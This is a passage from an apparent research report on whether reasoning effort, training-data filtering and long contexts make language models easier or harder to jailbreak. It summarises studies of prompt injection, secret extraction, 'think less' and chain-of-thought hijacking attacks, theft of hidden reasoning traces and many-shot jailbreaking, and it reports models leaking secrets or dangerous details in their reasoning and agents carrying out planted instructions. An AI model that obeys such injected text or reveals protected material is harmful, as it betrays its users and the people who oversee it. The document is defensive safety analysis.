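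These figures allow a very rough comparison with inference compute. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute helps about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. At that rate, making up for document filtering would take between 30 and about 1,200 times more inference compute, which a determined user could afford for a few questions. Making up for token filtering would take between 7,000 and about 100 million times more, well past the point where the gains usually flatten. Neither range is very reliable, because reasoning is a poor substitute for missing facts. Recovering the knowledge by reasoning alone probably takes more compute than these estimates, while a user who supplies the right documents could need far less.

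Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. The filtered models still got better at medical text with scale, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, are more worried about scale. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few dangerous documents that slip past a filter could do more harm. Instead of filtering, they let the model learn the dangerous subject but confine that knowledge to a small part of the network, which they delete after training. Only that part learns from examples labelled dangerous. They switch it off for examples labelled safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled examples on the dangerous subject then mostly change the same small part, because the related knowledge is already there.

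Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and after the deletion the model had learned only about as much from them as an ordinary model would learn from one million. They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining on biology, the same as after strict filtering, whereas it took 13 million after a leading unlearning method.

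This method deals with labelling mistakes, but it probably doesn't stop a model from using documents in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect it to share this weakness with filtering.

### What reasoning alone might recover

Suppose a developer removed everything about chess openings and chess history from a model's training data but left in the rules. With enough reasoning, the model could still work out a sound reply to an unfamiliar opening, but it would have to look up who won the 1927 world championship, which would take a single search.

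Some steps in dangerous subjects follow from general biology or chemistry, which developers try to keep in the model because so many people need it. Other steps depend on results that somebody had to discover by experiment. If those results are neither in the model nor in its context, more inference compute won't supply them.

It is harder to say whether search and supplied documents can restore practised skill. A model that has trained on thousands of similar problems may have picked up a sense of which approaches tend to fail, and no document fully describes that. Trial and error could replace some of this practice if the model can check its own attempts, as it often can with software. It is less practical in laboratory work, where each attempt may take days and somebody has to carry it out.

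None of these three studies varied reasoning effort on a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues could hardly have done so, because their models had not been formally trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Rathi and Radford used even smaller models, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text. It is therefore still unknown how much capability extra reasoning restores after filtering when no documents are supplied.

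The best available hint is that the unfiltered Claude models Zhu and colleagues tested gained far less from reasoning on WMDP Bio than on graduate-level science questions. This suggests a model mostly can't reason its way to the WMDP Bio answers, though models that already know most of them also have less room to improve. A filtered model would probably recover more on problems that require many steps of reasoning, as long as it still had the necessary background knowledge.

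### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published scores for a much larger model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

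Kimi K3.1 Pro probably retained whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking, so the result doesn't show that it reasoned its way back to what Moonshot had removed. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3 rather than training it from scratch. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the difference between them as mainly one of post-training, with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot took cyber material out of both the training text and the practice tasks, according to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. The result is therefore closer to a test of leaving a subject out of later training than of never training a model on it.

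The additional training raised the score by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, so about five-sixths of the gain survived the cuts. Most of that remaining gain presumably came from general practice at programming and long tasks, though some may have come from material on hacking that Moonshot missed.

A model trying to exploit a software flaw may be able to get much of the information it needs by reading the target program and running its attempts. That would make hacking ability harder to remove by filtering training data than biological knowledge, much of which comes from laboratory results that a model can't reproduce by itself.

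The drop is also somewhat larger than it looks, because the model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. A test hard enough to keep both versions well below a perfect score might show a wider gap.

Measuring how much reasoning contributed would take more than one score per version. Moonshot could run both versions at low and high effort. If the gap between their scores narrowed as effort rose, reasoning would be making up for at least some of the missing training.

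Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing a model that would extend what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, already solved 85.7% of the same tasks.

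## When more reasoning makes a model harder to attack

Removing knowledge from a model lowers the capability an attacker gets after a bypass. Reasoning can change the other factor in the useful-yield formula, the chance of a bypass. When a model answers immediately, it more or less has to decide in its first few words whether to comply. If it reasons first, it can separate the instructions in its input from the data, recall the relevant rule, and check a draft answer against that rule.

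OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) opened this line of research. It includes part of a model's reasoning chain during an attack. The attacker had filled one block of the prompt with 22 multiplication problems, each followed by the answer 42. The prompt opened with an instruction to ignore that block. The model considered continuing the pattern, noted that all the examples were inside the block, identified the one question outside it, and concluded that 42 would be wrong.

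### The experiments on o1

Zaremba and colleagues tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much the models reasoned, but didn't train them against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. In most experiments they also varied the attacker's resources, and they reported those results as a grid with the defender's compute on one axis and the attacker's resources on the other. Depending on the attack, they measured the attacker's resources by the length of the planted text, the number of tries an automated attacker got (up to 25), or the number of instructions hidden in a web page.

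Many of the tasks were deliberately artificial. The model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring text controlled by an attacker, who tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. This made it easy to tell whether an attack had worked. When the attacker planted worked examples, longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In a more realistic test, the model answered factual questions using a web page that contained planted instructions, and more reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings.

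More reasoning also helped in nearly all the tests against a much stronger attacker, who had the model's weights and could use them to optimise the attack mathematically, which an API customer can't do. But with enough freedom to optimise, the attack still worked well at the highest levels of reasoning tested.

Attack success rates don't always fall from the start as the model reasons more. When the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very low compute, succeeded more often with a little more reasoning, and then succeeded less often as reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first reasoned too little to carry out the attacker's instructions. Cipher jailbreaks fail on weak models for a similar reason.

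These results were encouraging partly because larger training runs had not brought the same benefit. In earlier research, models with more pre-training compute even tended to do worse on jailbreak benchmarks.

Zaremba and colleagues are careful about what reasoning can do. They list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its input into parts, such as instructions and quoted data.
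2. Rules exist that define what it should and shouldn't do.
3. It knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to a particular case, including cases unlike its training data, which are the ones attackers look for.

They claim that extra compute helps only with the fourth condition, and only imperfectly. In the multiplication example, o1 presumably could already distinguish the block from the question, and reasoning let it act on the difference. They compare the model to a judge, who may make better decisions with more time but can't fix a badly written law.

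### The same effect in open models

OpenAI disclosed little about how it had increased its models' reasoning, so nobody outside the company could repeat the experiments exactly. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, therefore ran similar tests on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi. They used simple software to hold each model to a reasoning budget, which ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the reasoning reached the budget, the software cut it off and made the model answer. If the model ended its reasoning earlier, the software prompted it to continue.

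In the prompt-injection test, each prompt contained a main instruction, some data, and an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. QwQ-32B, one of the Qwen models, ignored the unrelated instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. In the other test, the model had to protect a secret in its instructions from user messages designed to extract it. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time at the smallest reasoning budget and about 80% at the largest. Most of the other models also improved on both tests with more reasoning.

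Wu and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to the prompts, which stated the rule explicitly. With more tokens, the model could find the rule and follow it. This result is useful to a business that writes clear instructions for its own application, but less obviously relevant to a provider whose model learned its rules about dangerous subjects only in training.

The low end of these curves may exaggerate the danger of low-effort settings. Stopping a model after 100 tokens can leave it halfway through reading the prompt, whereas a commercial model at low effort has usually learned to reason briefly and finish. The improvements also apply only to the final answer, and longer reasoning can expose more if attackers can read the reasoning chain.

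### Harmful requests

A customer who asks for harmful help and also chooses the model's reasoning effort is a more important case for this report than prompt injection. The evidence that reasoning protects against this customer is much weaker than the evidence that it protects against prompt injection.

Wu and colleagues sent the open models direct requests for unsafe help in 45 categories, from personal insults to malware. Refusal rates barely changed as the token budget grew. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests at every budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

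Zaremba and colleagues got mixed results on o1. They gave an automated attacker a forbidden request and let it try any wording that might draw out the relevant information. The attacker succeeded within a few tries, however long o1 reasoned. Planting many examples of compliance in the prompt worked less than 5% of the time on the original requests. On a reworded set, it worked up to 25% of the time, and more reasoning didn't appear to help.

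But reasoning helped against known jailbreaks. OpenAI combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 jailbreaks from social media and academic papers, and scored the model only on the worst tenth of its answers to each request. This imitates an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best. The model's score rose almost steadily as it reasoned more.

More reasoning also seems to have helped against human attackers. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They tried to elicit erotic, extremist, self-harm and illicit content, and collected 20 successful prompts at each level. OpenAI then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

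| Reasoning level | Average attempts per success | Implied chance of success per attempt | Prompts from other levels that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

With 20 successes per level, each average is probably uncertain by a fifth or more, so the middle three levels are indistinguishable and the doubling between the lowest and highest levels is only moderately certain. The last column also makes the lowest level look slightly weaker than it is, because every prompt tried there had already worked against a model that reasoned more, while every prompt tried at the highest level had worked only against a model that reasoned less.

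Taken at face value, the chance of bypass fell by roughly half between the lowest and highest effort levels. After correcting for guessing, a fall of only about 26% in the chance of bypass would cancel the jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6's gain from maximum thinking on graduate-level science questions. If both figures applied to the same model, an attacker with one attempt would do better at the lowest effort. This calculation deserves little weight because the figures come from different companies' models, different subjects and different ranges of effort.

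### Whether ambiguity explains the difference

Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous rules for the flat results. Their automated attacker usually began by removing any sign of harmful intent, leaving a question about information with both good and bad uses. OpenAI's policies often allow a model to answer such a question. But the grader compared the answer with the original forbidden request and counted it as a success for the attacker. In one example, o1 described in general terms how people had got away with plagiarism in the past. The grader marked this as illicit help, though the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

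The best support for this explanation comes from a set of OpenAI's own rules that leave little room for interpretation. The attacker could again write any prompt, but with these rules, more reasoning made attacks less successful. Outsiders can't check how similar the two sets of requests were because OpenAI hasn't published the rules.

Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the open models. Wu and colleagues offer it only as a plausible interpretation, and some of their requests were plainly harmful. The models may instead have lacked a firm rule to apply. The prompts in the injection and extraction tests stated what the model should refuse to do, but for harmful requests the model apparently had to rely on its training. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by adding a written policy to the harmful-request prompts and repeating the test at each reasoning budget.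 If refusals then rose with reasoning, the original problem was that the models didn't know the rule.

An attacker who gets a useful answer has little reason to care whether the model broke its rules or followed rules with a loophole. A provider can close some loopholes by having the model refuse even innocent-sounding questions on the most dangerous subjects, though this makes it somewhat less useful to legitimate researchers. Reasoning would probably protect a model better under such strict rules, but neither study tested this on biological or chemical weapons.

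### Which models benefit

Extra reasoning also did little to protect o1 against images whose pixels had been slightly changed to make a model misidentify what they show. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that these images fooled a version of o1 about 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the most reasoning tested. They propose that inference compute helps more when the parts of an attack resemble something in the model's training data, so models that are already fairly robust should gain the most from it.

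McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related models that read both text and images. LLaVA-v1.5 had no training against altered images, FARE-LLaVA had a little, and Delta2-LLaVA had a lot. The attacker had the weights and adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. These models don't reason at length, so the researchers added compute crudely, by repeating a sentence in the prompt that contradicted the attacker's answer. With five repetitions, the average number of steps the attacker needed rose from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE-LLaVA and from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5. When the attacker could make only smaller changes to the image, the repetition also made FARE-LLaVA noticeably harder to attack.

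A second experiment is closer to ordinary reasoning. The models classified 200 altered images, either immediately or after describing what they saw. Describing the image first raised accuracy by 11 points for Delta2-LLaVA, 9.5 for FARE-LLaVA and 6.5 for LLaVA-v1.5. With so few images, the differences between these gains could easily be due to chance. Two much larger models without special training gained only 0.5 and 5 points, so size alone doesn't seem to be enough for a large gain.

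Extra reasoning can fail to help when an image description lacks the relevant information. McDonald and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet two descriptions of an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-v1.5 described the photograph as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" from that description at both low and high reasoning. With Delta2-LLaVA's description of a black bird, Claude chose the wrong bird at low reasoning and the right one at high reasoning.

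It is uncertain how far this applies to text. A cipher jailbreak is also unlike most training data, and a model that can barely read the cipher can't recognise a harmful request by reasoning about it. Strong models can decode many ciphers, so extra reasoning might help them both to spot the request and to answer it, but it is unknown which effect would be larger.

### Results from 2026 models

Anthropic has published some of the few recent comparisons of models with reasoning on and off. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports prompt-injection tests by the security company Gray Swan. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, without the extra probes Anthropic uses to detect injections.

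| Test | Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding, older attacker | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |

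Thinking lowered attack success in four of the six comparisons. The largest relative change was for Opus 5 operating a computer, where successes fell from about 100 in 2,800 attempts to five. But the successes came from only a few of the 14 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests.

The coding results for Opus 5 are hard to interpret because a cyberattack classifier diverted many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. None of Sonnet 5's requests were diverted in that test. Against the stronger attacker, thinking halved Sonnet 5's failure rate, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with all 40 without thinking.

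Anthropic's earlier cards don't establish whether more reasoning makes a model harder to attack. Gray Swan found that its runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because the API had started turning it on by default. Anthropic corrected the figures in the September card.

These attacks are all prompt injections. The card gives less information about misuse by the customer. In a test of 112 harmful computer tasks, Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%, but Anthropic averaged the results with thinking on and off, so the figures don't show which setting would help an attacker more. The comparison also doesn't cover low, medium or high effort, the choices left to customers when they can't turn thinking off.

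OpenAI attributes its recent progress mainly to training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI trains the model against an automated attacker and tests it partly on attackers kept out of training. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, on cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also credits new training techniques for this improvement.

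Such comparisons can overstate a new model's robustness. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks from prompts designed to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Still, the improvements between generations look larger than most of the measured effects of reasoning. If McDonald and colleagues are right, a better-trained model should also gain proportionally more from high reasoning effort. Neither company's published jailbreak results test that prediction.

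### Turning the reasoning down

Where reasoning strengthens a defence, reducing it can weaken the defence. A customer who wants harmful help can choose a low reasoning setting, even on models that don't let users turn reasoning off. A low setting may also make the model less capable, so it is most useful to attackers for requests that the model could answer well with little reasoning. A provider could limit this risk by setting a minimum level of reasoning.

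Honest customers can create the same weakness by accident. A business might run an agent at low effort to save money, and an attacker who plants instructions in a web page would then face a weaker defence without changing the setting. Published security tests could easily miss this, because Anthropic ran its browser tests at high effort and Gray Swan ran its wider benchmark with extended thinking on for every model.

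An attacker who can't change the setting may be able to shorten the reasoning through the prompt. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "think less" attack. They combined text that discouraged reasoning with 64 planted examples, and compared this attack with one that used only planted examples. The combination substantially reduced o1-mini's reasoning and often made the attack more successful. It worked much less well on o1-preview, though they tried only one such prompt and others might do better.

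The provider can detect this attack, because its servers count the reasoning tokens even when the customer can't read them. A monitor could flag answers with unusually little reasoning. Detection has probably become harder since 2025, now that models adjust their reasoning to each request and customers can openly ask for less. Fifty tokens of reasoning might be suspicious at high effort but normal at low effort, so the monitor would have to account for the effort setting and the difficulty of the task.

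A monitor should probably flag unusually long reasoning too. Zaremba and colleagues found that asking for more reasoning made the models safer on average, but at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where o1 reasoned longest than in the median case. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, a failure they call "nerd sniping". Their automated attacker sometimes caused this by distracting the model with work unrelated to the rule it was supposed to follow.

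## When longer reasoning makes a model easier to attack

Researchers who found that reasoning helps a model resist attacks mostly judged the model by its final answer. This can miss harm when the attacker can see the reasoning or the model acts before it answers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole reasoning chain, and in 2025 some commercial services, such as xAI's Grok, showed theirs too. Many models also call tools while they reason, so they can do damage before there is an answer to check.

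### Why a longer chain is more likely to contain something harmful

Wu and colleagues, who tested the 12 open reasoning models, argue that exposed reasoning should get riskier as it grows. A token is harmful here if it is part of something the attacker wants, such as a secret password. If the first 100 tokens of a reasoning chain include a harmful one, so does every longer chain that starts with those 100 tokens. The chance of at least one harmful token therefore can't fall as a chain continues.

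Working out how fast the chance rises takes an assumption. Suppose each token has at least probability p of being harmful, given everything before it. Each token is then harmless with probability at most 1 − p, and all L tokens are harmless with probability at most (1 − p)^L. That leaves

P(at least one harmful token in L) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 0.0001, the chance is at least about 1% for a chain of 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000. The tokens don't have to be independent, because p is already conditional on the earlier text.

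The assumption that the risk never drops below p is doubtful. Once a model's reasoning has reached a refusal, the rest of the chain may only draft a polite reply, with almost no risk per token. If the risk were 0.0001 per token for the first 1,000 tokens and zero after that, the total risk would stay at about 10% however long the chain became. The formula also counts a single token as a success for the attacker, although one word of a recipe is of little use.

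The argument also compares a chain only with a longer version of itself. A model set to high effort may write a different chain from the start, perhaps one in which it recognises the attack sooner. So the argument doesn't prove that raising the effort setting increases the risk.

### What the open models wrote in their reasoning

Wu and colleagues repeated their three tests but checked whether the reasoning chain contained the forbidden material, regardless of the final answer. The trend reversed, with robustness falling as the models reasoned for longer. On prompt injection, R1-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, fell from about 90% robustness with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Its robustness to secret extraction fell by roughly 60%. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40%.

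The prompt-injection figures don't fit a constant risk per token. A 10% failure rate within 100 tokens implies a risk of about 0.001 per token, and at that rate almost no chain of 16,000 tokens would avoid failure. Nearly a fifth of chains that long apparently did, which implies an average risk of roughly 0.0001 per token. Either the risk is highest near the start, where a model tends to go over the prompt's contents, or some prompts are much riskier than others and cause failures early.

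The method may also have made long chains look worse, because the software kept models reasoning until they had used up their budgets. A model that has already decided to refuse but has to keep reasoning might write things it would otherwise have left out.

Wu and colleagues caution that harmful text in the chain matters much more in some attacks than in others. The largest published drop, for prompt injection, is probably the least worrying. The planted instruction in that test was a harmless question, such as what books are made of, and the model failed if it answered. If the chain mentioned paper but the final answer ignored the question, that would apparently still count as a failure. But someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the model's final answer or actions, which text in the chain alone doesn't do.

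When an attacker wants a secret, a leak in the model's reasoning is as bad as a leak in its answer. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) measured how often models leaked protected personal records. Turning thinking on reduced leaks in the final answers of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked something once the reasoning was counted too. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, an open model, rarely leaked records in its answers, but half of its replies exposed them when the reasoning was included. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found a similar trade-off. As reasoning budgets grew, the answers became more cautious, but the reasoning gave attackers another place to find private data.

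Harmful requests are the case closest to misuse by a customer. A model may work out how to do something dangerous in its reasoning, then refuse to help. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports several such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output. Under jailbreaks, 33.2% of R1's final answers were safe, compared with 18.9% of its reasoning chains. Some of the unsafe chains gave direct help, while others contained only general information produced as the model looked for a safer answer.

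An attacker who can read a model's chain of thought can get something useful from either the reasoning or the final answer, so each attempt is more likely to bypass the safeguards. The reasoning may be less useful than a full answer, since a model that switches to refusing partway through leaves it unfinished.

### When the attacker can't see the chain

Hiding the reasoning chain doesn't help if the model acts while it is reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested this by telling open models that they could call tools inside their reasoning, then planting instructions to make an unsafe call. The robustness of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% with a budget of 100 tokens to about 87% with 8,000. Part of that drop may occur simply because a model with only 100 tokens has little room to call a tool. The models also had no built-in ability to use tools this way, so Wu and colleagues present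 the experiment only as a proof of concept.

Later tests on real agents had mixed results. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking on and off. Thinking made attacks through the agent's own code more successful for every model in all three settings, by as much as 42 percentage points. It also made the agents more vulnerable to false information from tools, but it helped against forged memories of earlier conversations. The models seemed to trust their code and tools, and thinking longer about a false premise doesn't correct it.

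*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that thinking raised the success rate of prompt injections against Qwen-Flash in nearly every scenario. For one type of attack on a banking agent, the rate rose from 33% to 66%. The paper suggests that thinking made the model better at carrying out the attacker's instructions but no better at noticing them. By contrast, thinking lowered attack success in most of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injection, which may well explain the difference.

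Attackers can also sometimes recover a reasoning chain the provider meant to hide. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 competition in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their reasoning. Both models did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That rate is low, but the competitors worked mostly by hand.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more serious failure. A flaw in how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled encrypted reasoning let ordinary API customers read the hidden text. On 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered reasoning mostly matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported, so the text was probably close to complete. At the prices of the time, recovering 10,000 chains of up to 12,000 tokens from Anthropic's models would have cost about $720.

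Panfilov and colleagues also used the flaw as a jailbreak. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 a question about car theft, and it gave a harmless answer about how manufacturers could prevent it. But the recovered reasoning named vulnerable makes and described the weaknesses thieves exploit. Developers train models to keep harmful details out of their answers but are reluctant to train the reasoning in the same way, because that could make it less useful for detecting misbehaviour. This was one fairly mild example, and a model might refuse sooner on a subject such as biological weapons.

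The attacks stopped working after Panfilov and colleagues reported them to the companies. But in October 2026, the security company Xint disclosed another flaw that had exposed the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). Hiding a model's reasoning clearly makes harmful reasoning harder to get, but a safety case probably shouldn't assume that the reasoning will always stay hidden.

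Even without such a flaw, an attacker can train a model to write a plausible reconstruction of the hidden reasoning from the answer and a short summary. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that training other models on these reconstructions improved them. The reconstructions are less of a threat here because an attacker can't rely on them to contain a secret or a dangerous detail that appears only in the original reasoning.

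### Attacks on the reasoning itself

Longer reasoning can also make the final answer less safe, even if the attacker never sees the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) tested an attack that first draws a model into long, harmless reasoning. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on each of four commercial models. The models' internal signal for refusing weakened as their reasoning got longer. If the same thing happens when a customer raises the effort setting, both factors in the useful-yield formula increase.

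The total amount of reasoning may matter less than how much of it concerns safety. *RAPO* (2026) found that safety made up 27.9% of the reasoning when a model refused an attack, but only 15.7% when the attack worked. That share fell as the attacks became more complex. A model can easily use thousands of extra tokens on a puzzle without considering whether it should solve it.

Raising the effort setting did not stop some of these attacks. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested three on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort, and two of them succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level. More effort does help gpt-oss in other circumstances. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that when harmful intent was spread across a long document, the larger model's rate of safe responses rose from 7% to 76% with more effort. This may be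 because the model had to infer the harmful intent in the long documents, whereas the attacks in the first study had already interfered with its reasoning.

Agents face a related problem when a web page or file contains text that resembles their own reasoning. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested this on large open-weight models in a simulated computer network. Planted text in the style of the target model's reasoning succeeded up to 50% of the time. Ordinary instructions with the same malicious goals never succeeded.

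### Whether reasoning models are safer overall

In the broadest comparison so far, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families with 56 jailbreaks and several attacks that imitate a model's reasoning. They ranked each model by the attack that did best against it, and the three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The ranking can't show that reasoning made these models safer, because they also differ from the rest in their developers, release dates and safety training.

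A better test is to switch thinking on and off in the same model. Li and colleagues did this with ten models and published detailed results for four of them on a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the share of responses they judged unsafe before they added any imitation reasoning.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on: answer only | Thinking on: answer or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
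| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the answer or the reasoning is unsafe, and by that measure thinking raises the average unsafe rate by 7 points. If the attacker can read only the answer, the average rises by 1.5 points. The three Qwen models get worse, while GLM-4.5-Air gets better. Most of the increase on this benchmark therefore comes from letting the attacker read the reasoning.

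Thinking did help against the strongest attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's response, as some APIs allow. On one benchmark, this attack succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 35.2% of the time with thinking off and never with it on. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, though, thinking lowered the success rate by only 5.8 percentage points, and the attack still worked on many models.

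Ri, Panigrahi and Arora offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026). They gave four open models about 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,900 harmless ones, and sampled 32 responses to each with thinking on and 32 with it off. For between 70% and 97% of prompts, the majority decision to answer or refuse was the same with thinking on as with it off. Where thinking changed the decision, it made three of the models, including Qwen3-8B, more willing to answer both harmful and harmless prompts. It made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both, and no model got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

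Ri and colleagues also found that the decision whether to refuse came early. They could often predict it from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Once a model had written a fifth of its chain, the outcome rarely changed, even when the later text appeared to reconsider the request. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that longer budgets barely affected refusals of harmful requests. It is also a reason to doubt the constant risk in Wu and colleagues' formula, although a model can still write something harmful before refusing. All four models were fairly small, and the strongest commercial ones may deliberate more effectively.

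Thinking also has opposite effects on safety in different model families when models plan actions for robots. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), thinking raised the safety score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 37.4 points and lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models by 4.9 and 12.5 points. DeepSeek's model also became much better at producing workable plans, so its higher safety score may partly reflect better planning.

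How a developer trains a model to reason probably matters more than whether the model reasons. Li and colleagues found that one attack's success rate rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's reasoning. Commercial models also differed when an attacker wrote the start of the response. On one benchmark, this raised the rate of unsafe responses from 1.5% to 75.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made no difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

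A lower jailbreak success rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because a reasoning model can be more useful to an attacker once it complies. Zhou and colleagues found that jailbreaks worked 74% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and 85% of the time on DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. But when they asked both models to deceive a simulated victim by email, R1 scored 2.89 out of 5 for manipulation skill and V3 scored 2.17. R1's jailbreak rate was about an eighth lower than V3's and its skill score was a third higher, which suggests that R1 could be the more dangerous of the two despite refusing more often. This comparison is rough, because the numbers come from separate tests and a skill score isn't a success rate.

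## How long contexts affect refusals

Users choose how much text to put before a request as well as how long the model reasons. An attacker can fill a long context with hundreds of examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, which makes the model more likely to answer the next one. The attacker can also spread a harmful request across a long document so that no single passage states it.

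### Many-shot jailbreaking

At the start of 2023, models could typically read about 4,000 tokens at once. A year later some could read a million or more, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). The paper named an attack in which the attacker writes a fictitious conversation with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds the real request. The attack requires API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT didn't let users insert an invented history.

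In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested prompts containing up to 256 examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, or about 70,000 tokens. Against Claude 2.0, five examples didn't work, while 256 worked consistently on requests involving violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods. The examples could work even when they covered a different subject from the attacker's request, so the attacker didn't need to have the dangerous information already.

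The effect followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

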